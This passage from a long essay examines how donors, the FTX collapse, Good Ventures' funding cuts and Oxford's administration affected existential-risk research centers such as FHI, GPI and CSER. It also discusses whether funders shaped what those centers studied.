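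3. **The recipient offers a defense.** A recipient may keep what it received if it acted in good faith and gave value in return. It has to show both. A supplier who sold FTX computers at a normal price could do so. A center that accepted a grant honestly has good faith but usually gave no value, since research that benefits humanity doesn't help to repay FTX's customers.
4. **The recipient looks for an exception.** Congress protected some charitable gifts in 1998, after bankruptcy trustees had pursued churches for members' donations. The rule generally covers gifts of up to 15 percent of a person's yearly income. It doesn't cover gifts from companies, or gifts made with actual intent to defraud.
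5. **The estate sues or settles.** It normally has two years from the bankruptcy filing to bring a case, which for FTX meant until November 2024. Having already spent the grant on salaries is not a defense, so a center could owe money that it no longer has.

The estate can also pursue people who received the money from the first recipient, unless they gave something of value in return, acted in good faith, and didn't know the original transfer could be reversed. Money in this field often passes through intermediaries. A fellowship program that gave FTX money to students, for example, might have had to worry that the estate would seek repayment from the students as well as from the program.

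A claim against Oxford or Cambridge would have been harder to win than one against an American center. In 2012, in *Rubin v Eurofinance*, the UK Supreme Court refused to enforce an American bankruptcy court's judgment of this kind against defendants who had not submitted to that court. The estate would probably have had to bring a fresh case in England, where courts can also reverse some gifts by insolvent companies, so English centers still faced some risk.

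The best-known settlement involved Effective Ventures, the charity that had handled some of the centers' grants. In December 2023 its British and American arms agreed to pay the FTX estate about $26.8m, the full amount they had received from FTX in 2022. Settling spared them a trial and possibly a larger claim.

The case could have affected GPI even if GPI took no money from FTX, because Open Philanthropy had recommended a grant to GPI through Effective Ventures ten months before the settlement. Money given for a stated purpose normally has some protection from an intermediary's other debts. But a center that uses an outside charity to avoid university delays is still exposed to that charity's legal troubles, which can at least cause worry and delay.

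### Emergency money and budget cuts

Within weeks, other donors tried to fill part of the gap. Scott Alexander, a blogger who runs a small grants program, described two efforts in an email. JanB, a member of the effective altruism forum, published it with his permission. Open Philanthropy was matching affected groups with donors who might give more than $250,000. Nonlinear, a smaller organization, accepted smaller amounts, though some forum members had doubts about it. The Future Fund's former staff advised Open Philanthropy because they knew the grantees best.

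Alexander warned donors that both teams wanted to do as much good as possible and also to show that charities in the movement would not be stranded when a funder disappeared. He thought this would make them "unusually willing" to rescue groups that fell short of their usual standards. He considered that honorable but advised people who didn't care about the movement's reputation to choose their own charities. Most of the affected groups worked on pandemics, forecasting, AI and other speculative causes, so a donor who gave without choosing would mainly be supporting those causes.

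Open Philanthropy paused most of its new commitments to existential-risk work in November 2022 while it considered how to divide its money across a field that had just lost its second-largest source of funding. Groups that had never applied to FTX could therefore suffer too, because they now faced more competition for the remaining money.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London charity, gives the clearest figures on how a shortfall affected one research group. It studies ways to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale, especially from conflict between advanced AI systems. Its appeal for 2023 reported a sudden shortage of money "due to recent events". The center cut its planned budget by 30 percent, and staff took voluntary pay cuts. After these savings, it had enough money for six months.

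The charity did not name FTX, and cryptocurrency prices had also fallen sharply that year. The timing still makes FTX's collapse the most likely cause, either directly or through other donors who lost money in it.

It needed to raise $750,000 to extend its runway from six months to nine, long enough to apply to a large funder in the first half of 2023. That implies spending of $250,000 a month, or $3m a year, after the cuts, so the original budget was probably a little over $4m. A further $1.42m would have extended the runway to a year and reversed some of the cuts. Plans to expand its work with new researchers were affected first. According to the appeal, an introductory course, a summer fellowship and a retreat all depended on raising more money.

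The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2023 budget was much smaller than its 2022 budget, according to its *Transparency* page. The group was still operating in October 2026, with money from individuals and from institutions that include Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It had no university to pay its staff, so they accepted lower pay.

### Money received and money promised

After FTX failed, some grantees had money they might have to return, and others had been promised money they never received. JanB thought the second situation was "pretty common". A researcher might have left a job, or a center might have offered someone a post, because the Future Fund had approved a grant that it never paid. These grantees had no grant money for the estate to claw back, but they had already taken on costs.

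American courts sometimes enforce a pledge to a charity, particularly if the charity has spent money in reliance on it. But most charities with unpaid pledges from FTX had little reason to sue after it went bankrupt, because a charity that won would only have joined the other creditors, including customers who had lost their savings.

Accounting rules can hide the difference between money a center has received and money donors have only promised. Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* describe the usual American practice, under which a charity counts a donation as revenue when it receives the money or when the donor promises it unconditionally. Suppose a center spends $1m a year and has $200,000 in the bank and an unconditional promise of another $800,000. Its accounts may show $1m, which looks like enough for a year. If the donor fails before paying, the center has enough for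 about ten weeks.

After November 2022, a center that had recently received an FTX grant couldn't treat the money as fully its own. If it spent the grant and FTX's bankruptcy estate then demanded repayment, the center would have to find the same sum again. If it held the money until the deadline for lawsuits passed, the research might be delayed by two years. People at several funded groups told reporters anonymously that they feared repayment demands.

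FLI faced neither problem with Buterin's gift. He owned the tokens and had delivered them, and FLI had sold them by the end of 2022. After that, neither a crash in Shiba Inu nor Buterin's change of mind could reduce what FLI held.

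## Did donors shape what the centers studied and said?

Open Philanthropy thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic, and so did many of the researchers it funded at FHI. The foundation may have chosen FHI because FHI already held that view (selection), or the money may have led FHI to adopt the view or spend more time on it (influence). Either would produce the same agreement, so the agreement alone does little to show which happened.

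Donors can influence organizations without giving them instructions. Dreiling and García-Caro (2025), in *Philanthropy, Public Funding, and the Future of Academic Freedom*, describe a slower process called channeling, in which organizations adapt to a donor's priorities to keep their funding, and the range of acceptable dissent narrows over time. This is a general theory about foundations and social change, not a finding about research centers, but it is close to the concern that critics of existential-risk funding raise.

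Donors can also change a field by choosing whom to fund, even if no researcher changes their mind. Suppose ten people study risks from AI and ten study risks from climate change, and a donor who worries mainly about AI pays for ten more AI researchers. AI's share of the field rises from half to two-thirds, though the donor has pressured no one. People arguing about donors are often making different points here, and both sides can be right. Defenders point out that nobody pressured the researchers, while critics object to what the field as a whole now studies.

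Dates can help separate selection from influence. If a center took up a subject before a donor arrived, the donor didn't cause it to do so, though the money may have kept the work going. Comparing centers with different funders can also help if the centers are otherwise alike, but they seldom are. The most direct evidence would be a study that a researcher dropped for fear of a donor's reaction, but such cases rarely become public.

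### FHI's turn to AI

According to Sandberg's history of FHI, the institute moved away from its subjects because it was short of money, and could return to them once it had plenty. In the early years, its researchers felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognize as academic. Faculty members from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels, which limited whom it could hire. Amlin's insurance project was a detour from FHI's own subjects. Open Philanthropy later provided what Sandberg calls "generous and unrestricted funding", which let FHI expand as it thought best.

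If that is right, academic and commercial funders distorted FHI's research more than its rich donors did. There is probably a good deal of truth in this, but a center is likely to feel free when its funder shares its goals. The largest parts of the 2018 award went to biosecurity, AI governance and a training program, so the money was less flexible than "unrestricted" suggests.

FHI took Amlin's money partly out of need. Its management said at the time that FHI depended heavily on the insurance work to keep key staff, because a grant had not been renewed. But FHI also liked to seek money that other existential-risk groups couldn't get, so that it wouldn't take funding away from them.

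FHI's turn toward AI seems to have come before its money from Musk and Open Philanthropy, which is evidence against the idea that large donors caused it. FHI's members had worried about AI for years, and it was one of several topics at their 2008 conference on global catastrophes. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk. The chapter on AI soon grew beyond what he had planned and eventually became *Superintelligence*. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind spoke and attendees received an early manuscript of Bostrom's book. Sandberg dates FHI's turn to AI to about then. Musk's money came four years later, and Open Philanthropy made its first grant to FHI in 2016.

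FHI won one relevant grant in 2011, £1.2m from the Oxford Martin School to study "future transformative technologies", a description that fits AI. The program brought in Vincent Müller, whom Sandberg credits with much of the success of FHI's AI conferences. But the book was well under way by then, so the grant more likely helped pay for a change that had already begun. The program also produced research that nobody had planned. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne used it to develop their well-known estimate that 47 percent of jobs may be at risk from automation.

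FHI's descriptions of itself are also strong evidence that Open Philanthropy funded a center that already thought much as it did, rather than changing how the center thought. In 2016, the year Open Philanthropy began funding it, FHI said on its website that it pursued questions that were critically important, unduly neglected, and open to some useful new insight. Effective altruists choose causes by almost the same criteria. But FHI had used similar terms in its first progress report in April 2006, before the effective altruism movement had a name. The report said that FHI chose questions that were "amenable to analysis" and where new insights would most improve humanity's ability to navigate its future.

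Money affected how much FHI did more than what it studied. FHI had four salaried researchers in its early years, including Bostrom, and about 40 staff at its peak just before the pandemic. Its AI governance program began in 2017, the year of Open Philanthropy's first large grant, and became FHI's biggest team. FHI had its own reason for starting the program, since its researchers had come to think that technical safety work would not be enough if governments and companies used AI badly, but it could hardly have built a team that size on its old budget. FHI also expanded into subjects further from its main funder's interests, including population ethics and the physical limits of what future civilizations could achieve.

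The FHI member who complained about chasing academic money added that it would be unfortunate if private funders held the less relevant work against the institute. This risk gave FHI a reason to stick to subjects private donors cared about, though by the member's account it preferred those subjects anyway.

### Centers with different funders

The centers' subjects vary with their funders, but so do their founders, their host departments and the years in which they worked.

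| Center and period | Main funders | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| FHI, 2005–2010 | Oxford Martin School, EU | Human enhancement, global catastrophes, how to reason about uncertain futures |
| FHI, 2011–2016 | Oxford Martin School, Amlin, private donors | AI safety, automation, insurers' models |
| FHI, 2017–2024 | Open Philanthropy | AI safety and governance, biosecurity, whether AI could be conscious |
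| GPI, 2018–2025 | Open Philanthropy | Ethics and economics of the long-term future, later more on AI |
| CSER, from 2012 | Templeton, Isaac Newton Trust, FLI and many others | AI, biological risks, climate, volcanoes, nuclear war |
| CFI, from 2016 | Leverhulme Trust | AI, increasingly its present effects on society |

CSER is the natural comparison for FHI because it studies the same broad problem at a similar university. It has had more varied funding and has worked on a wider range of hazards, as one would expect if donors shape research. But other explanations fit equally well. Rees, one of CSER's founders, is an astronomer with broad interests in global threats, whereas FHI's founder was a philosopher who had become absorbed in AI. CSER also already had an environmental program when Grantham's environmental foundation gave to it.

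Open Philanthropy's list of grants included none to CSER at the end of 2021, although some of its money had reached the center through FLI. The foundation may have preferred centers that already shared its priorities. Or CSER may have kept its research broad because nobody offered it £13m to build up teams in AI and biosecurity. Two centers are too few to tell which explanation is right.

CFI shows that a center's research topics can change a lot without pressure from a donor. Its work spread well beyond existential risk while it had one main funder, the Leverhulme Trust, which had let applicants choose the topic.

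The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) may be the most useful case because its main funder, Open Philanthropy, stayed the same. GPI's publication list has thirteen philosophy papers on risks from AI, all dated 2023 or later. Open Philanthropy had made AI a priority by 2016, two years before GPI opened, so if GPI had simply followed its funder, these papers should have started to appear sooner. Publication dates lag behind the work, and at least one of the papers goes back to about 2021. Even so, the surge of interest in AI after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 seems to explain the timing better than GPI's funding does.

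### What scholars have found about philanthropy for AI risk

There is little research on this small group of donors. The fullest account is Campos and Schiff's chapter *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. It reports that Open Philanthropy had given $330m to work on extreme AI risks by 2023, and that this let the foundation "express its strategic preferences and ideology" in many ways, including training young researchers, holding conferences, supporting academic work and helping to start new organizations.

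However, much of the history in Campos and Schiff's chapter suggests that donors chose existing ideas to fund rather than shaping them. FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote most of the influential early articles on AI risk, and their ideas then attracted the money. Researchers still use concepts the two groups emphasized, such as "corrigibility", meaning that an AI system accepts correction. Campos and Schiff also report the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". They attribute this partly to a shared culture that grew up around MIRI and online forums.

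Their account of the years after 2015 gives donors a larger role. A group that included Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky was more hopeful than MIRI about making AI safe. It expected AI to improve gradually, and it favored experiments on existing systems and close work with AI companies. Disagreement between a funder and its grantee is better evidence about the funder's influence than agreement is. Open Philanthropy kept funding MIRI despite their disagreement, but the growing field increasingly adopted Karnofsky's outlook.

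Campos and Schiff also warn that close friendships between funders and AI companies may make funders reluctant to support work that looks hostile to the industry. They give no example of a funder refusing a grant for this reason. FLI was relying on Buterin's unconditional gift when it called for a pause in AI training in 2023, so its case may be relevant. But FLI's leaders chose that campaign, and nothing suggests that another funder would have stopped them.

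The chapter relies on published history and argument, and its authors call for interviews and historical research to test its claims. It can show that the donors had the means to influence the field, but not what researchers would have studied without them.

The philosopher David Thorstad suggests in *Billionaire philanthropy* that philanthropists tend to favor the methods that made them rich, and that most people find it hard to think badly of institutions that helped them succeed. He thinks this may partly explain why effective altruists have been unsympathetic to critics who want large changes to political and economic institutions.

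Readers of the essay argued over whether this was fair. One objected that Thorstad was explaining away his opponents' views before showing that they were mistaken, and that someone could just as easily attribute his own views to the politics of humanities departments. Another replied that people normally treat a conflict of interest as a reason for concern without first proving bias, especially when grantmakers rely on information they can't publish. Both have a point, since a conflict of interest is a good reason to look for bias but doesn't show that bias exists.

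A third reader observed that Open Philanthropy had funded work on criminal justice when most effective altruists had little interest in it. If so, the donors sometimes followed their own priorities rather than the movement's.

### What industry sponsorship has done in other sciences

Health researchers have studied this question for much longer, looking at corporate sponsors. Alice Fabbri and her colleagues found 36 articles on how corporate money affects the choice of research topics, according to the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018). Nineteen showed that companies tend to favor research on things they can sell. Drug and device makers fund studies of drugs and devices. Food companies fund studies of single nutrients, which they can add to products, more than studies of whole diets.

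A study of projects sponsored by food companies shows the size of the effect. About 40 percent dealt with lack of exercise as a cause of ill health and 10 percent with highly processed food, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. The figures cover only Coca-Cola and a research center belonging to Mars, because only they had published enough detail to analyze. Even if every exercise study is sound, the public can be misled if hardly anyone is paid to study sugar.

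The National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) calls this "distracting research", a term from a talk by Lisa Bero, one of Fabbri's co-authors. Her example was a research center funded by five tobacco companies. The center paid for a large body of peer-reviewed work on subjects such as carpet fumes and whether office plants improve the air. It also funded a smaller set of projects on secondhand smoke, without peer review, which lawyers used in court.

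Sponsors can affect conclusions as well as topics. Bero and a colleague compared reviews of the evidence on secondhand smoke, allowing for topic, year of publication and peer review. Only the sponsor was associated with the reviews' conclusions. The odds that a review found secondhand smoke harmless were almost 90 times higher if the tobacco industry had paid for it.

The evidence is less settled for university research as a whole. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?*, a study of who sets the biomedical agenda, notes that some studies found that industry ties had skewed academic topics, while others found no significant effect. It adds that many of these studies relied on interviews and surveys, in which researchers may not notice outside influences on their own choices. Sandberg's history calls for similar caution, because he can reliably say that the Amlin work felt like a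 detour, but he may not have been able to tell whether Open Philanthropy's priorities had slowly become his own.

Researchers' opinions about funding have a similar weakness. In Fabbri's review, those who took industry money tended to see a larger role for industry in choosing topics. They may have changed their minds after taking the money, or taken it because they saw nothing wrong with it. *Alcohol industry involvement in science*, a review of what alcohol researchers think, quotes the view that funding bias is "subtle and pervasive" but warns that this is an opinion, not an empirical finding. *The 'snowball effect'*, a study of researchers who took alcohol money early in their careers, says that little research exists on how scientists decide whether to seek such funding.

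None of this applies neatly to existential risk. Coca-Cola gains if people worry about exercise instead of sugar. Moskovitz and Tuna had no comparable commercial reason to want FHI to study pandemics, and AI safety research could hurt the AI companies in which Moskovitz and Tallinn have invested. The finding most likely to apply is that money pulls research toward subjects the funder cares about. There is less reason to expect donors to existential-risk work to suppress findings that the risks are serious. The unwelcome findings for them would be that the risks are small, that the field studies them badly, or that their money would do more good elsewhere.

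Researchers on industry funding also have better evidence. Lawsuits in the 1990s led to the publication of more than 70 million pages of internal tobacco documents, which historians can use to learn what the companies intended. Outsiders have no comparable records from the foundations and centers that work on existential risk.

### The dispute over "Democratising Risk"

In late December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER released "Democratising Risk", a paper that criticized their own field. They argued that the field lacked a rigorous and safe method and relied too heavily on what they called the techno-utopian approach, a combination of longtermism, utilitarian ethics and transhumanism (the hope that technology will greatly improve human beings). They also argued that decisions about humanity's future should be more democratic.

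The account that Cremer posted with the paper caused as much argument as the paper itself. She wrote that more than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them sought out as likely skeptics, and that the published version was the 28th. She said some reviewers were generous and helpful, while others alleged poor scholarship or bad intentions. According to Cremer, some people, often senior scholars in the field, tried to stop publication, largely because they feared that criticism of leading effective altruists would cost them funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy.

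Cremer and Kemp said from the start that they didn't know whether the fear was warranted. When people pressed Cremer, she said she had found the senior scholars' reasons unconvincing when she asked for them. She added that her own dealings with Open Philanthropy's staff suggested the fear was unfounded. She worried that the foundation might behave well while researchers with some power over junior colleagues acted as if it wouldn't. She and Kemp did not name the scholars, out of respect for their privacy.

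This charge is harder to answer than one of censorship by a donor, because a foundation can't easily correct a fear that people express only in private. FHI's contracts usually lasted two or three years, and by Sandberg's rough estimate only 30 percent of the people it hired were offered an extension. A junior researcher there would have had good reason to listen to a senior colleague who advised against publishing, whatever Open Philanthropy thought. Some reviewers may also have simply disliked the paper and found it easier to mention the funders than to say so.

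MacAskill replied quickly, though he was on holiday and had only skimmed the paper. He said he was sorry for what the authors had gone through, and that he was keen to fund or otherwise encourage serious criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. He invited people interested in such work to write to him and promised to consider their suggestions by the end of January. Several readers praised the reply, and it is good evidence that one of the movement's most influential figures wanted criticism, or at least wanted to appear open to it. The reply is consistent with what Cremer reported, because the scholars may have been afraid without cause.

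A more detailed defense came from a former employee of one of the movement's main charities, who was about to start work at Open Philanthropy. This person argued that the foundation had given FHI a steady flow of grants and supported dozens of other AI organizations, and that people at these organizations must have written many things it disagreed with. The writer called it "inconceivable" that the foundation would cut off FHI over one paper. CSER had no direct grant from the foundation to lose. The writer also reported looking hard for a clear case of funders punishing criticism and finding only vague accusations.

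The argument from FHI's grants is reasonable but weaker than it looks. The grants came before the paper, so they show how Open Philanthropy treated a center with varied opinions, but not how it reacted to a public attack on the field's foundations. Later grants couldn't show that either, because Oxford had already frozen FHI's fundraising. A funder can also make an individual worry about their next job without cutting off a whole institute.

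Just over a year later, ten anonymous authors published a long critique of effective altruism. In it, they responded to critics who had asked them for examples of work that fear had suppressed. They said nobody should expect many, since fear keeps such work from appearing, but they offered their own essay and "Democratising Risk" as examples.

One researcher replied that it was circular to publish under a pseudonym and then cite the pseudonym as proof that people have to hide. The researcher pointed to critics whom the movement had rewarded, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had challenged its views on economic growth while still very young. The researcher added that no one had shown that Cremer and Kemp had faced the hostility they described.

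The anonymous authors are right that suppressed work leaves few traces. But examples would also be lacking if nobody were suppressing anything, so their absence doesn't support either side. Evidence could come from emails, earlier drafts, or an anonymous survey asking researchers whether they have dropped a project for fear of a funder. Cremer said that many people had thanked her privately for writing something they would not have dared to write. Their thanks suggest that fear was fairly common, though not that it was justified.

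The episode is limited evidence of donor influence. It rests mainly on the account of two people with a stake in the dispute, about conversations that nobody else has described in public. It does support the narrower claim that some people in the field believed criticism was financially dangerous and acted on that belief. For a junior researcher, the effect could be much the same as real pressure from a donor, although the paper did appear.

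### Thorstad's papers against the case for existential-risk work

Thorstad joined GPI as a postdoctoral researcher in 2020. In an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Jacob Haimes, he said that money from effective altruists paid for most of the post and that he began working on longtermism because it was part of the job. He had previously been interested in bounded rationality, the study of how people with limited time and knowledge should make decisions. The funding therefore affected what he studied, but he still became one of longtermism's most persistent academic critics.

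His best-known argument attacks a step that many people take for granted, that a high risk of extinction makes it more important to reduce the risk. The simplest version assumes that every century carries the same risk r of extinction and that each century humanity survives is worth one unit. The expected value of the future is then

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20 percent a century, the future is worth 4 units, and at 1 percent it is worth 99. Cutting the risk by one percentage point in this century alone adds 0.01/r units, where r is the risk per century.

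| Risk per century | Expected value of the future | Gain from cutting this century's risk by one point |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 99 | 1 |

The same reduction is worth one-twentieth as much in the table's most dangerous world as in its safest, because even if humanity survives this century in the dangerous world, something else will probably destroy it fairly soon.

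*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) develops the argument from a model by Toby Ord, an FHI philosopher, and Thomas Adamczewski. Someone who believes risk is high can answer the argument by holding that the danger is temporary. If risk is 20 percent now but will fall ten-thousandfold after this century and stay low, surviving this century opens up an enormous future. Thorstad told Haimes that the most popular reason for expecting such a fall is that very advanced AI will protect humanity, and he finds that reason weak.

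A later version, *High risk, low reward* (2023), appeared in the journal *Philosophy and Public Affairs*. Another paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), argues that common calculations exaggerate the value of reducing these risks, partly by ignoring the other dangers that would remain. Thorstad also wrote against the singularity hypothesis, the idea that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it is far more intelligent than people. AI has advanced very fast since he wrote that paper, and he may turn out to be wrong. Whether or not he is right, the paper's inclusion on GPI's list is evidence about donors' influence there.

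These papers criticize the reasoning that leads donors to pay for existential-risk research, and GPI gave them considerable help. GPI published the first in its working paper series in March 2022. It also posted Riley Harris's summary of *High risk, low reward* on the effective altruism forum (Harris's *Summary* (2023)). After Thorstad moved to Vanderbilt University, GPI kept him as a senior research affiliate, according to Bio(un)ethical's *David Thorstad*, a podcast interview. He also edited a book of essays on longtermism with two GPI colleagues, including Hilary Greaves, a former director of the institute who defends a strong form of longtermism.

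Open Philanthropy made at least three more grants to the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) after the first paper appeared. Thorstad has received Open Philanthropy money himself and, as of the interview, held a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. GPI also published awkward results from other researchers, including Christian Tarsney's "The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism" and an economics paper titled "Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective? Not in Standard Population Models".

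Thorstad's papers are the clearest evidence that donors' money could fund research that undermined their case for giving. They don't show that every critic was equally free. GPI was a center for academic philosophy and economics, where a good objection in a leading journal counts as a success for everyone involved. Cremer and Kemp were also criticizing how the field makes decisions, which may have felt more personal to their senior colleagues.

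Thorstad doesn't think his case settles the matter. He credits effective altruists with being unusually willing to listen to people who think they are wrong. But he told Haimes that when very large funders enter a small academic field, "everybody is saying what those very large funders want to hear". He thinks this can happen however good the funders' cause is, because donors can use money to gain influence that others have to win by argument.

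For years Thorstad had published criticism of the movement that paid for his work, and had named it, but in the same interview he was careful about his employer. Vanderbilt was then considering whether to accept conditions from the Trump administration in return for preferential treatment. Thorstad said he would rather not say more about his opinion of the offer because he didn't have tenure.

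## What happens when a funder loses interest or a university will not take the money?

The scholars who warned against publishing "Democratising Risk" feared losing Open Philanthropy's money. Two and a half years later, some groups did lose it, mostly because of the subjects they worked on and their associations.

In June 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes" and by default take on no new causes in the near term. These sub-causes received less than 5 percent of its yearly grants and less than 10 percent of the money in any one program. Good Ventures expected its total giving through Open Philanthropy to keep growing, and it stressed that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision.

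A cut of only 5 percent by a foundation can be a very large loss for a grantee. If Todd's rule of thumb is right, a group in one of the areas the foundation abandoned might have to replace four-fifths of its income.

### Which causes lost support, and how grantees found out

Good Ventures did not name the areas. *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, 2024) gave the example of research on digital minds, meaning AI systems whose experiences or interests might matter morally. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore the subject, but Good Ventures did not plan to fund it.

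Members of the effective altruism forum worked out more of the list. One named wild animals, all invertebrates (including farmed shrimp), gene editing and digital minds. Moskovitz partly confirmed this by using insect welfare as an example in his replies. Habryka reported that Lightcone Infrastructure could no longer get grants either, although Good Ventures still wanted to fund its field, AI safety. He called the policy a blacklist of certain methods, associations and conclusions. Moskovitz accepted that he had made the exclusions broad because he couldn't know every grantee.

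Habryka was one of Open Philanthropy's harshest critics, but the foundation's other exclusions make it less likely that it was punishing him for his criticism. There is no sign that people working on shrimp had quarreled with the foundation.

Good Ventures told the grantees immediately affected before it told the public. Berger apologized to them for the surprise and for Open Philanthropy's failure to anticipate it. Neither he nor Good Ventures said publicly how long the existing support would last. One forum member compared the decision to a mass layoff, for which American law requires longer notice than for a single dismissal. Workers who lose similar jobs at the same time compete for few vacancies, and grantees in an abandoned area likewise have to approach the same few donors at once.

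Good Ventures hoped other donors would step in. But it published no list of what it had stopped funding, so a donor who cared about shrimp had no official way to learn that shrimp groups needed money. Moskovitz said he had chosen to explain less because people used the details to attack his decisions.

### Moskovitz's reasons

The official explanation was that Good Ventures had expanded too fast, and that each new cause took more of its leaders' time than they had expected. Some readers suspected this was a polite way of saying that Moskovitz and Tuna didn't believe in the work. Moskovitz replied at length and gave reasons that went well beyond a shortage of time.

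Reputation was one of them. He thought research on digital minds encouraged people to believe that AI is dangerous only if machines become conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. In his view, AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. He worried about the effect on the movement as well as on himself. But he objected when readers reduced everything to public relations, and listed energy, attention, stress and political influence as scarcer than money.

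Moskovitz also felt responsible for what grantees did later, and had found that the public held him responsible too. In 2019 he and Tuna funded a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial figure who became San Francisco's district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work, but many people in the city blamed Moskovitz, who said he hadn't even voted for Boudin. Moskovitz had also thought about insects for a long time without being convinced, and said he would rather see a donor who felt strongly about them take over.

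He wrote that he didn't sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgment. Donors have paid for nearly every grant that Coefficient's leaders approved, but refusals of this kind don't show up in that record, because staff stop recommending shrimp grants once they know the donors won't pay for them.

Moskovitz also accepted Habryka's report that the decision had a chilling effect, apparently on Open Philanthropy's own staff. He said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it. The donor's own admission is better evidence of a donor inhibiting people than the anonymous fears Cremer described, though he was relying on Habryka's account of how the staff felt.

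Moskovitz didn't want to be the field's dominant donor. He had hoped that FTX's arrival was the start of more varied funding, and its collapse renewed his worry. Habryka complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from working on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants, both of which could have helped other donors to give. Moskovitz regretted the lost time and accepted much of the responsibility. Berger called such heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk", especially for work on global catastrophes.

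On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures would now consider grants for research on digital minds. Good Ventures would also consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work and a few smaller areas, such as macrostrategy, the study of how present choices affect humanity's long-term prospects. The update did not mention insects or wild animals. Research on digital minds had been excluded for more than fifteen months, longer than many small groups could survive on their reserves.

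### Did the cuts reach any of the five centers?

There is no sign that any of the five lost a grant because of this decision. CFI, FLI and CSER relied mainly on other donors, and FHI had closed two months earlier. If FHI had survived, it might have lost funding, because macrostrategy was one of its main subjects and it had started a program on digital minds.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was the center most exposed to a funder losing interest, because it had relied heavily on Open Philanthropy and was moving into digital minds, a subject that Good Ventures did not want to fund. GPI lists nine philosophy papers under "Digital Minds", none dated before 2024.

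### Did GPI close for lack of money?

GPI closed at the end of July 2025, thirteen months after Good Ventures' announcement and two months before the change of mind about digital minds. Nobody involved has publicly linked the closure to either event. In its closing statement, GPI describes its publications, workshops and former students, and says it expects a wider community of researchers to continue the work. The statement gives no reason for the closure, financial or otherwise.

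Open Philanthropy's grants seem at first to support a financial explanation for GPI's closure. A four-year grant dating from June 2021 would have run out at about the time GPI closed. In August 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended a further £2,005,206 over two years for general support, which brings its known grants to GPI to about $17.6m.

However, GPI's departing director, almost certainly the economist Eva Vivalt, had already warned against reading its finances this way. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt had announced a leave from the University of Toronto to run GPI. Some time before the closure, a member of the effective altruism forum suggested that a shortage of money explained some of GPI's recent choices. The director agreed that funding was "not as free as it was previously" and that this called for some adjustment, but said GPI's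 funding had never been as concentrated as Open Philanthropy's website suggested. GPI had other funders, some grants paid for work many years ahead, and the dates on the website did not match when GPI applied for or received the money.

The director also denied that GPI had cut back a fellowship for doctoral students to save money. The director said that the program took up a lot of researchers' time at one point in the year and that most of its benefit came from a few exceptional participants, so running it less often and more selectively would keep most of that benefit. The commenter who had raised the question apologized and corrected the comment.

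A director has some reason to reassure staff and future applicants, and this one named no other funders and gave no figures. Still, the director knew the accounts, while outsiders were guessing from a list of grants. The statement doesn't show why GPI closed, since GPI's finances could have worsened afterwards.

Other factors may have contributed to GPI's closure. Its director was resigning for personal reasons and leaving an acting director in charge. GPI had also come to expect that most of its influence would come through researchers at other universities, which the director took as a sign that the field had matured. This shift may have given the institute less reason to continue. But this is speculation too, and the cause of the closure remains unknown.

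### How FHI left much of its largest grant unspent

Unlike a group that Good Ventures had dropped, FHI still had a main donor willing to pay, but it couldn't use the money. Sandberg says a large part of the 2018 grant remained unspent, and blames the Faculty of Philosophy's limited capacity for hiring and then its hiring freezes.

He gives no figure, but if Open Philanthropy never released the part of the award that depended on hiring, a rough estimate is that it kept more than £4m. FHI may also have received money that it couldn't spend.

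Hiring had been difficult even before the freeze. According to Sandberg, FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose home discipline wasn't philosophy, or anyone without a conventional academic career. This was a serious handicap because the institute wanted computer scientists and biologists. According to Ough, FHI also grew larger than the faculty that housed it, and the faculty's small administration had to process FHI's appointments.

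The freeze on hiring and fundraising began in 2020. Ough reports that the university occasionally allowed an appointment after negotiation, but the effect was severe because FHI's contracts ran for only two or three years and about 30 percent were extended. At that rate, a staff of 40 with no new recruits would fall to about 12 within three years, however much money the institute had. By June 2022 FHI's headcount was back to its 2017 level.

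Open Philanthropy kept funding FHI for a time. In April 2021 it recommended another $3.1m for the institute's Research Scholars Programme, which had been unable to recruit a new group that January. A former employee later wrote that the program still hadn't been able to take anyone on.

Small sums could get stuck as well. Carrick Flynn, a former FHI administrator, needed 308 emails to release one small grant, which at five minutes each would be almost 26 hours of work. In the discussion that followed Sandberg's history, he insisted that he had not exaggerated the number of emails.

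The most serious example may be a forecasting project from the first months of the Covid pandemic. FHI researchers produced forecasts that reached 10,000 users a day, along with analysis for officials in several governments. Jan Kulveit, who led the work, wanted to add medium-range forecasts for the whole world, which could have warned of a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered to pay. According to Ough, the university found it too difficult to accept the grant, partly because the project would have hired outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened. Nobody can know whether governments would have acted on the warnings. A forecast of a second wave is useful only before the wave comes, so even a delay of a few months could have made the grant pointless.

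### Asking a donor to speak to the vice-chancellor

Staff told Ough that FHI asked Open Philanthropy to argue to Oxford's vice-chancellor, who runs the university, that FHI should have more autonomy, and that Oxford took this badly.

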